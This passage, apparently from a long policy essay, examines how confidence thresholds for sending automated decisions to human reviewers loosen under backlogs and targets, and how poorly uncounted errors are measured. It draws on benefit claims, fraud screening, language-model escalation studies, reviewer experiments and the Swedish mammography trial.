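*To Defer or Not to Defer?* reaches a similar result for confidence scores, where loosening means lowering the threshold. One simulation holds the accuracy of the automated answers fixed and varies only the speed of the human experts. When an expert finishes a case every round, the average threshold is 0.875 and 99.4% of answers are right; when an expert finishes one only about every fifth round, these fall to 0.27 and 77.1%. If the queue is full, no case goes to a person, whatever its score.

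The same thing happens in the benefit example, where a review costs £20, an error costs £1,000, officers get 1% of cases wrong and the threshold is 0.97. Suppose 240 claims are waiting behind the one on an officer's desk, a review takes 7.5 minutes, and an hour's delay costs each claimant £1. Reviewing the claim holds up 240 people for 7.5 minutes each, or 30 hours in all, which adds £30 to the cost of the review. The threshold becomes

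1 − 50/1,000 − 0.01 = 0.94

With 500 claims waiting, the threshold drops to just under 0.91, even though the system and the officer are as accurate as before. Dana's claim therefore goes out unreviewed with the wrong amount.

If the queue clears, the extra cost disappears and the threshold returns to 0.97. The queueing model is the only theory of drift that predicts this recovery. If an agency's threshold stays at 0.94 long after its backlog has gone, congestion can't be the whole explanation.

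### Errors that nobody records

An agency that loosens its threshold and checks its own records for signs of harm is likely to find them reassuring. The table uses the same 100,000 hypothetical claims as before and assumes that officers find 80% of the errors in the claims they review.

| Confidence threshold | Errors that officers find | Wrong decisions that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8,240 | 3,060 |
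| 0.90 | 7,400 | 3,900 |
| 0.80 | 5,600 | 5,700 |

The system makes 11,300 errors in every row, but loosening the threshold moves some of them from the column the agency can count to the one it can't. Between the first row and the last, the number of errors found falls by about a third, and the override rate rises from 16.5% to 28% because the easier claims no longer reach an officer. To a manager, the fall in errors found looks like good news and the higher override rate looks like better targeting, but the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants has nearly doubled.

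In the selective labels problem, an agency learns the right answer only for some cases, and an earlier decision determines which ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as judging a new system with data collected under the old one. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which researchers were already studying in 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they misjudge the accuracy of the first test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare assessment and financial auditing among the other fields affected by selective labels.

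The problem gets worse when the agency trains its system on the cases that officers reviewed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model learns how likely a claim is to be wrong given that somebody already thought it worth reviewing, not how likely claims in general are to be wrong.

A run of good luck can then end review of a whole class of cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* tested a rule that relies on the average accuracy seen so far at each confidence level. If the first few reviewed cases at some level happen to be right, the rule stops sending cases at that level to people, so there are no more verified answers to correct the estimate. Across 100 runs with the same language model and the same kind of mathematics problems, the share of cases sent to people ranged from 15% to 31%. The extra loss compared with the best possible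 policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that sent fewer cases to people tended to do worse. The paper's own method avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until there are enough reviews.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) study the same problem on social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Their algorithm sends some posts to reviewers mainly because the reviewers' answers will improve later decisions. It never has more than one such post waiting, which keeps the added work small. A benefit agency could do something similar with random checks, but these are easy to cut during a backlog because they don't shorten the queue.

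### Drift without a calculation

The reviewers in the queueing model weigh benefits against drawbacks, but research on accidents describes safety margins shrinking in organisations where nobody has done so.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which draws on decades of industrial safety work at Denmark's Risø laboratory, describes an organisation as working inside three limits: going broke, overloading the staff and having an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves the work away from the first two limits and toward the third. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they last.

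Backup safeguards hide this movement, because nothing visible happens when one fails. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had each tried to make cost-effective decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could see the combined effect. In a benefit office, the software supplier may count on officers to catch errors, the officers on the audit team, and the audit team on claimants to appeal, so each can trim its own checks and see no harm.

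Unlike the queueing model, Rasmussen's account implies that review will thin out even without a backlog, because the pressures to save money and effort never stop, and that several safeguards will weaken at once. A wider safety margin won't help for long, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the limit is, which for a benefit agency would mean telling staff the error rate among the automated cases. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation of the theory that reproduces the drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not that real offices behave this way.

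The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger using interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She concluded that NASA managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the accepted explanation that they knowingly broke them under pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a raised risk, then analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. They judged the next damage against the new standard. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

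The engineers had reasons to be reassured. Most flights had no booster damage, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Senior reviewers oversaw a vehicle with 60 million parts and could question only what the engineering teams showed them. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers charted booster damage against temperature across all the launches, which the team responsible for the boosters had never done, and found a clear link with cold weather.

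Suppose a benefit office lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.93 during a winter backlog and sees no rise in complaints. By spring, 0.93 is the normal setting, and a proposal for 0.91 looks like a small change. Vaughan's account predicts a ratchet, in which the threshold stays down after the backlog clears because staff sincerely believe that standards haven't slipped. Each change would be properly approved, but compared with the previous setting rather than the original 0.95. An auditor looking for broken rules wouldn't find any, and punishing rule-breaking wouldn't prevent the drift.

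Performance targets add another kind of pressure. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examine the English health service in the 2000s, when the government combined targets with what they call "an element of terror". In their view, governing this way means assuming that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole and that cheating doesn't matter. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* separates a few good measures, such as waiting times, from more imperfect ones, such as death rates, and from a still larger area with no usable data. When an organisation meets its targets, outsiders can't tell whether all is well. In a benefit office, the days until payment are easy to measure, while errors in automated claims usually fall in the area with no data.

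Targets can also work as intended. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, judged that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" under this regime. Claimants waiting for money would probably welcome a similar fall.

If a target causes the loosening, it should follow the target's exact wording. Under Canada's 28-day target, a manager who cares about the figure gains by hurrying a claim through on day 27 but not on day 29, so review should be lightest just before the deadline. None of the other theories predicts a jump at day 28.

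### Has the system simply improved?

The automated share can also rise because the software has improved and fewer cases need human review. This must often happen, and it may explain much of the rise in automated injury coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bartolucci and Vivo hold software quality fixed, but they acknowledge that feedback and better models may reduce errors over time. If an agency's system now makes half as many mistakes, reviewing as many cases as before would waste officers' and claimants' time.

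The cost rule gives a partial test of whether a lower threshold is justified. Its threshold, 1 − c/L − e, has no term for how good the system is. If a well-calibrated system improves, its scores become more decisive and more claims pass the same 0.97 threshold. The improvement therefore justifies automating a larger share of claims, but not, by itself, lowering the threshold. To defend a cut from 0.97 to 0.94, the agency would need another reason, such as reviews becoming more expensive, officers making more mistakes than it thought, or the old scores having been too cautious. Under an average error target, better results on easy claims would be enough to justify the cut.

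This test needs a dated log of threshold values, model versions and queue lengths. Threshold cuts that follow new model versions suggest that the model improved, while cuts that follow backlogs or staff losses suggest workload pressure. Timing alone can't distinguish the two, since agencies often buy better software because they have a backlog.

The agency can learn more by keeping a fixed set of past cases with verified answers and running them through the old and new models, each at the old and new thresholds. The four results show how much of the rise in the automated share came from the model and how much from the threshold. The set will go out of date as the kinds of claims change, so someone has to keep adding to it.

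The most direct evidence comes from random checks of claims that score just above the cut-off. With a calibrated system, about 3% of these are wrong at a threshold of 0.97 and about 6% at 0.94. If the agency checks 500 of them before the change and 500 after, it has roughly a six in ten chance of detecting the difference, rising to about nine in ten with 1,000 each time. At 7.5 minutes each, 1,000 checks take 125 hours, although a proper check that includes an interview takes much longer.

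Without such checks, a real improvement is hard to prove. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the more accurate of two language models sent fewer mathematics problems to the expert, so halfway through the run it had only 2,649 verified answers, compared with 9,901 for the weaker one. An agency with an excellent system can therefore have as little evidence about its performance as an agency that has stopped reviewing its system's decisions.

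*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains what can be estimated in this situation. A precise estimate requires that every kind of case has some chance of review and that the recorded data explain which cases people chose to review. Otherwise, the data may support only a range of possible values. A strict threshold fails the first condition because claims above the cut-off have no chance of review.

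*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) suggests a partial way around this: comparing decision-makers who would have treated the same case differently. Agencies that set different thresholds in different offices have unintentionally made this comparison possible. A claim scoring 0.92 goes to an officer in an office with a threshold of 0.95 but is decided without review in one with a threshold of 0.90. If the two offices receive similar claims, the errors that officers find in the first can be used to estimate the errors that go unnoticed in the second. The comparison doesn't work if one office serves mostly seasonal workers and the other mostly salaried staff.

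## Tests on recorded cases

The queueing models describe hypothetical reviewers, but researchers can get somewhat closer to real office conditions by running past cases through a system and comparing its decisions with the recorded outcomes. This puts no claimant at risk and lets them test many thresholds on the same cases. However, the records may be wrong, and researchers usually have to simulate the reviewers.

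### Thresholds inside language models

Under the cost rule, an official picks a threshold and the software applies it. When a language model handles cases and chooses which to escalate, there may be no written threshold, but the model still behaves as if it had one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured these implicit thresholds in eight models, two from each of four families.

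The test used five sets of recorded human choices. They covered hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan applications that a lender approved or rejected, Wikipedia comments that crowd-workers labelled toxic or harmless, pairs of films that viewers had rated, and survey answers about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The model read a case along with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It predicted the human choice, then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case for human review. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

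Every model escalated less as its accuracy rose, but the thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even for cases the model would certainly get right. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the cost rule puts the threshold at 75%, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model had a threshold of 81%, compared with 56% for the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%, compared with 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An agency that moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to get better answers would have lowered its review threshold by 38 points without changing its policy. Newer models have since replaced these, and eight models are too few to rule out every pattern, but an agency can't assume that the next version will escalate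 like the last.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

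A confidence score can also be accurate on one kind of case and much too high on another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* asked models each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. On school mathematics, the smaller model's score was close to its real accuracy. On medical exam questions, the two main models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, a policy that treated the score as the model's real accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method tested.

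Instructions somewhat improved models' decisions about when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and measured how often they made the lower-cost choice. The smaller Qwen model rose only from 62.0% to 63.9% with the cost information. Longer reasoning alone had no effect on it, but the two together raised its rate to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the cost information alone, and to 87.1% with longer reasoning as well.

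Training worked much better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice in almost every test, including those on film ratings, which were not in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that wrong figure. Its success rate at the four-to-one cost ratio then fell to between 48% and 68%. An agency can therefore use training to fix the model's arithmetic but still has to measure the accuracy.

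### Automating only on fresh evidence

Accuracy measurements go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tests a rule that withdraws permission to automate when there is too little evidence or the evidence is too old. The system approves payments with low risk scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst.

Analysts also carry out random checks, which Deng calls audits, and the results arrive after a delay. For each possible cut-off, the rule takes the results so far and calculates the highest error rate that is statistically plausible. It then adds an allowance for age, which is the average age of the evidence multiplied by the fastest rise in the error rate that managers think possible. The system may act alone only if

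highest plausible error rate + (fastest rise per period × average age) ≤ error limit

Any payment outside a permitted range goes to a person.

On one day in the online-payment data, the rule used 6,643 audited payments, which had 85 errors and an average age of about 15 days. The highest plausible error rate was 1.906%, just under the limit of 2%. The system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and sent 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. If managers had allowed for the error rate rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, instead of assuming no rise, the highest plausible rate would have been about 2.06%, and the system would have lost its permission to approve payments at that cut-off.

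Deng trained the scoring model on earlier transactions and tested the rule on later ones, revealing the recorded labels of a random sample after a simulated delay. The three main datasets were online payments, two days of European card payments and Bitcoin transactions. In the table, a period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for Bitcoin.

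| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Settled by the system, assuming no rise in errors | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Examined by a person, including random audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Periods in which reviews exceeded 30% of cases | 8.8% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Periods in which reviews exceeded 50% of cases | 0% | 40.8% | 10.8% |
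| Settled by the system if errors may rise by 2.5% of the limit each period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The second and third rows add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some of the cases that the system settles. The workload also rose above its average at times, as analysts examined about 35% of card payments in the median hour but had to examine all of them in at least one hour in twenty. This is partly because it took nearly seven hours on average to gather enough evidence for the rule to permit any automation, and the test lasted only 24 hours.

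Under this rule, cutting random audits during a backlog can make the backlog worse. For online payments, auditing 10% of cases gave the lowest total workload of the four rates tested. At 5%, the audits produced too little evidence to permit as much automation, and analysts had to examine 27.0% of cases. At 30%, the audits added enough work to raise that share to 37.6%.

The rule's weak point is its allowance for rising errors. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change, so someone has to choose the allowance. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly over the limit, the rule wrongly permitted automation in at most 4.06% of runs when the allowance was correct. That maximum rose to 60.59% with half the correct allowance and 99.96% with none. But the last row of the table shows how much automation a cautious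 allowance can prevent. A manager with a backlog would have a strong reason to pick a small one, and the records would still show that the office had followed the rule.

### The stress test that the rule failed

Deng also tested the rule on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts and wrote down the expected result beforehand. As the assumed monthly rise in errors grew to 10% of the limit, automation was supposed to fall and then stop, with every application going to a person. The system still decided 99.21% of the applications itself, and all ten runs failed the test.

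The result followed from the rule's arithmetic. The evidence was only one month old, so the allowance used a tenth of the error limit, and the audits had left room for an allowance of 71% to 91% of the limit. For online payments, where the evidence was about 15 days old, the same 10% per day would have used one and a half times the limit. Deng concludes that the point at which work returns to people must depend on the age and strength of the evidence for each cut-off, rather than on a single rate of change used everywhere.

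The 2% limit was also very lenient for this dataset. Only 4,289 of the 324,334 applications in the test months were fraudulent, or 1.3%, so a system that approved every application unread would have met it. A benefit agency could easily make the same mistake. If 1.3% of its claims are wrong, a 2% limit on errors among automated claims would let it stop reviewing claims altogether.

### Limited and tired reviewers

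Deng counts reviews but does not consider who does them. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) give each reviewer a quota and look for the best way to assign the cases. They also used synthetic bank-account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts, because few large public datasets record decisions by several people.

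One model flags suspicious applications. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each flagged case, using past cases that each had only one analyst's decision. A solver then divides each batch among the analysts and an automated classifier to minimize the expected cost of mistakes while keeping everyone within quota. The average cost of mistakes fell by 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, the method clearly beat the main alternative, which takes cases one at a time and gives each to the best available analyst. In the sixth, the method did about as well as assigning cases at random.

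An agency short of staff could use this to get better decisions from the same number of reviews instead of loosening its threshold. The experiment can't show how much this would reduce the need for a looser threshold, because it fixed the classifier's share at around a tenth of the flagged cases. Another problem is that the best analysts may get the hardest cases and then look worse in their performance reviews, so Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly assigned cases too.

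A quota does not account for analysts tiring during the day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate reviewers whose accuracy rises a little as they warm up and then falls with each further case. Their system learns when to send cases to the reviewer and when to decide them itself, while keeping the reviewer's share of cases between a minimum and a maximum, for example 55% and 65%. Fatigue therefore changes which cases reach a person, but the total stays roughly the same. The drift-tracking rule that Mou and colleagues propose has no such minimum.

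The method's benefit depends on how badly reviewers tire. On a photo-sorting task where simulated reviewers' accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases, Zhang and colleagues' method got 72.4% of answers right, averaged across all levels of automation, compared with 67.4% for the best older method. When reviewers stayed accurate, the gap was less than a percentage point. One test used a fatigue curve from real readers of mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, but it applied the curve to images of colon tissue. The simulation also assumes every case is equally tiring.

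Mou and colleagues came closer to a true replay by using the recorded answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Their chest X-ray test is weaker evidence because they took a pattern of radiologists' performance over a working week from an earlier study and exaggerated the decline so that differences between the methods would show up.

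### What the records leave out

The loan test in *Act or Escalate?* counts an answer as correct if it matches the lender's decision. If the lender turned away people who would have repaid, a model scored better by rejecting them too. The hotel test has a firmer basis because it checks whether the guest cancelled. A benefit agency that replays old claims and treats the officers' awards as correct would measure how well the system imitates its officers, including their mistakes. To measure accuracy, it would need people to rework the claims from scratch, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its 1,000 injury reports. Missing labels can also distort results. Deng had to drop the unlabelled Bitcoin transactions, which may have been easier or harder to classify than the rest.

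Public agencies' files are also messier than a table of payments. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a family's file, but they couldn't correctly identify the notes relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases. The study attributes this to the professional judgement the task requires. It didn't test when a model should act alone, but a model that misses relevant notes has a poor basis for estimating its confidence.

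Replays leave out the pressure to clear the queue by a deadline. In Deng's card-payment test, reviews went over the 30% limit in more than half of the hours, and the simulation recorded this and moved on. In an office, payments would have waited, analysts would have hurried, or someone would have raised the error limit or cut the allowance for old evidence. A replay can estimate how many errors would follow from a new limit or allowance, but not how people under pressure would respond.

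## Experiments with people who review a system's output

A replay relies on an assumed rate at which reviewers catch errors, such as the 80% and 50% in the example of 100,000 claims. Experiments can measure this rate because the researchers know which of the answers they show people are wrong. If the rate falls, review has become weaker, even if the threshold hasn't changed.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

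*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing benefit-office staff. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other programmes but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules, on topics where official audits often find mistakes. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right on average. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% to 100%.

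On 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered these questions correctly 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where it fell by about two-thirds. People working alone mostly got these questions right, so wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

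If Dana's officers corrected only 18.5% of the wrong awards they reviewed, about 9,400 wrong decisions in 100,000 would reach claimants at a threshold of 0.95, three times as many as if they caught 80%. A real office would probably do better, because the 35 questions were harder than average and the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas Dana's officer phoned the employer.

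Caseworkers also rejected good suggestions. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76% on average, 27 points higher than without a chatbot but about 20 points lower than if they had copied every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored only 65% even when the chatbot was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

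The caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimates was almost zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. An agency that tracked only the override rate might therefore have seen a similar rate whether its system was right half the time or always.

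### Advice that suits the reviewer

In other experiments, professionals deferred little to the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large one, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers showed 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of applicants each and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned money according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

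Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those given the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, people followed the two models equally often, and they followed neither very closely. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Even so, the models changed whom people favoured. People deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men.

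Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. They also found that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, although those preferences had no more influence with a model than without one. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override and were concerned that they got no feedback on how decisions turned out. An office staffed by such reviewers would report a high override rate, which could be mistaken for careful oversight, but its decisions would still reflect some of the system's bias. European law relies on human oversight to limit such harm. In its summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

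Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both automation bias and selective adherence (following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs). Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither bias. This third study took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

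In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

Selective adherence matters for benefit claims because agreement between an officer and a system can look like two independent checks. If an officer suspects that people with several part-time jobs under-report their hours, and the system flags them more often, the officer will tend to confirm the flags. The override rate for that group would then be low because the flags match the officer's suspicion.

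The results of an experiment seem to depend a great deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that did used online crowd-workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to check properly. This is somewhat reassuring for public agencies, although an officer with a daily target who never learns how a claim turned out may not have much more incentive than a crowd-worker.

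### Effort, time and habit

Reviewers can usually accept a system's answer with one click, but correcting it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

A daily target discourages that extra effort. Suppose an officer has to finish 60 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 7.5 minutes each. At a threshold of 0.95, about 12 of the 60 will be wrong. If the officer finds ten of them and each correction takes another 20 minutes of phone calls and forms, the corrections take 200 minutes and leave just over four minutes to read each claim. An officer who corrects nothing has the full 7.5 minutes and always meets the target. The agency could remove much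 of this pressure without changing its threshold by counting a correction as several finished claims.

The experiments with caseworkers and with personnel and banking professionals did not vary how many cases people had to finish, so they don't measure throughput pressure directly. Gosciak and colleagues did record time, and found that caseworkers with chatbot suggestions took a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for those without. Both groups sped up over the 45 questions. Accuracy rose slightly for those with suggestions and fell slightly for those without, so working faster did not clearly reduce accuracy. Almost 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but they were not significantly less accurate than the rest.

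A session of forty-five questions is short. The radiologists in the study that Mou and colleagues cite got worse at clearing healthy women within a single morning, and that result is a better guide to what a full day's caseload might do.

The Los Angeles caseworkers didn't notice even large differences in the chatbot's quality. Reviewers are often said to relax as a system improves, and the queueing model predicts this too, but they would first have to notice the improvement. The caseworkers' behaviour depended more on habit. The more often a caseworker had agreed with the chatbot so far, the more likely they were to agree the next time, though the effect was small. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked. They also point to child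 welfare experts in the UK who did correct erroneous advice.

People can also come to rely on a system less. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* covers the Los Angeles experiment and a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot, in which caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time.

None of this rules out officers becoming less careful over years. Over shorter periods, a different risk looks more likely. If a supplier retrains a model and it gets worse, officers may agree with it as often as before, so their reviews would not reveal the decline.

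### One radiologist or two

The best evidence that an agency can safely reduce review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a risk score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read.

Software gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the image unaided and then looked at it again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged scores above 9.8, meant to be the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the alarm was obviously false. The trial reduced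 the amount of checking, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the automated share was zero.

The developers had designed the scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms. In the Swedish population only 7% scored 10, so 92% had a single reader. Even a carefully designed fixed threshold can send a different share of cases to extra review than its designers planned.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the workload and the cancers found among all roughly 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

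| | AI score and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, the same reduction that Lång and colleagues had found in interim results from 80,000 women. The radiologists still detected a larger share of the cancers, and the difference was statistically significant.

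Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, so they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in view of the work saved. The top of that range is just inside the limit, so the trial shows that the new procedure isn't much worse on this measure but leaves open whether it is better.

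The trial's AI group had fewer second readings but also had scores and marks that the other group lacked, so the results don't isolate the effect of fewer readings. All scans were read at one centre, with one brand of software and mostly experienced radiologists. The AI group also had more in situ cancers, 68 against 45, and some of these might never have caused harm. Non-randomised studies cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also found more cancers, with detection 17% to 18% higher when AI supported the readers.

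### One cancer in 5,000 scans

The Swedish figures show why someone might want to go further. At the interim stage, single readers had found six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. At 50 readings an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours on these mammograms for each cancer found. Among women whose mammograms scored 10, one in 14 had cancer.

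People tend to miss more of what they seldom see, and Lång and colleagues tried to use a related effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. False alarms stayed level overall, so they saw no sign of harmful automation bias, but they warned that over-reliance could develop over time if radiologists came to regard the system as proven safe. A radiologist who reads thousands of normal, low-scoring images in a row has good reason to stop expecting a cancer.

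A further step would be to stop reading low-scoring images altogether. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect on past mammograms, using a sample with an unusually high number of cancers. If examinations scoring 1 to 5 had gone unread, radiologists would have had 54% fewer examinations to read, but would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening, or 1.6%. Another 74 of the 305 interval cancers also scored 1 to 5. Radiologists had already cleared those women, so skipping the reading wouldn't have changed their results, but it would have removed any chance of a more careful reader catching the cancer. The Swedish trial did not test this step, because it always kept one radiologist.

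Rare errors are a particular problem for random checks in a benefit office. In the invented example, at a threshold of 0.95, the system is wrong on one in five of the claims that officers review but only one in fifty of those it settles, so random checks of settled claims have people looking where errors are rarest. If a checker went through 1,000 settled claims and missed half of the 20 errors, the agency would record an error rate of 1%. It would conclude that the system is better than its scores suggest and have an argument for loosening the threshold. German tax staff did not deepen their random checks.

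An agency can reduce this problem by mixing random cases with flagged ones and hiding the score, as DWP does for benefit advances. It could also add old claims with known errors and count how many the checkers find. If they find half, the agency can double its estimate of the number of errors.

### What a benefit agency could copy

The Swedish routing rule and software version stayed the same throughout the trial. Lång and colleagues report no changes to the procedures after the start, so the results apply to the original rule, not to one loosened in a busy month. A benefit agency can also keep its threshold fixed for a trial period, since it sets the threshold itself, but it would need its supplier to hold back software updates.

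Random assignment gave the trial a fair comparison. The image system assigned each examination to one of the two groups after the radiographer had taken the images, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The comparison group let them measure the new procedure against what radiologists achieve in practice. Two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. Benefit decisions need the same kind of baseline. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food-stamp denials in the United States are incorrect, so an automated process could make many mistakes and still improve on current practice.

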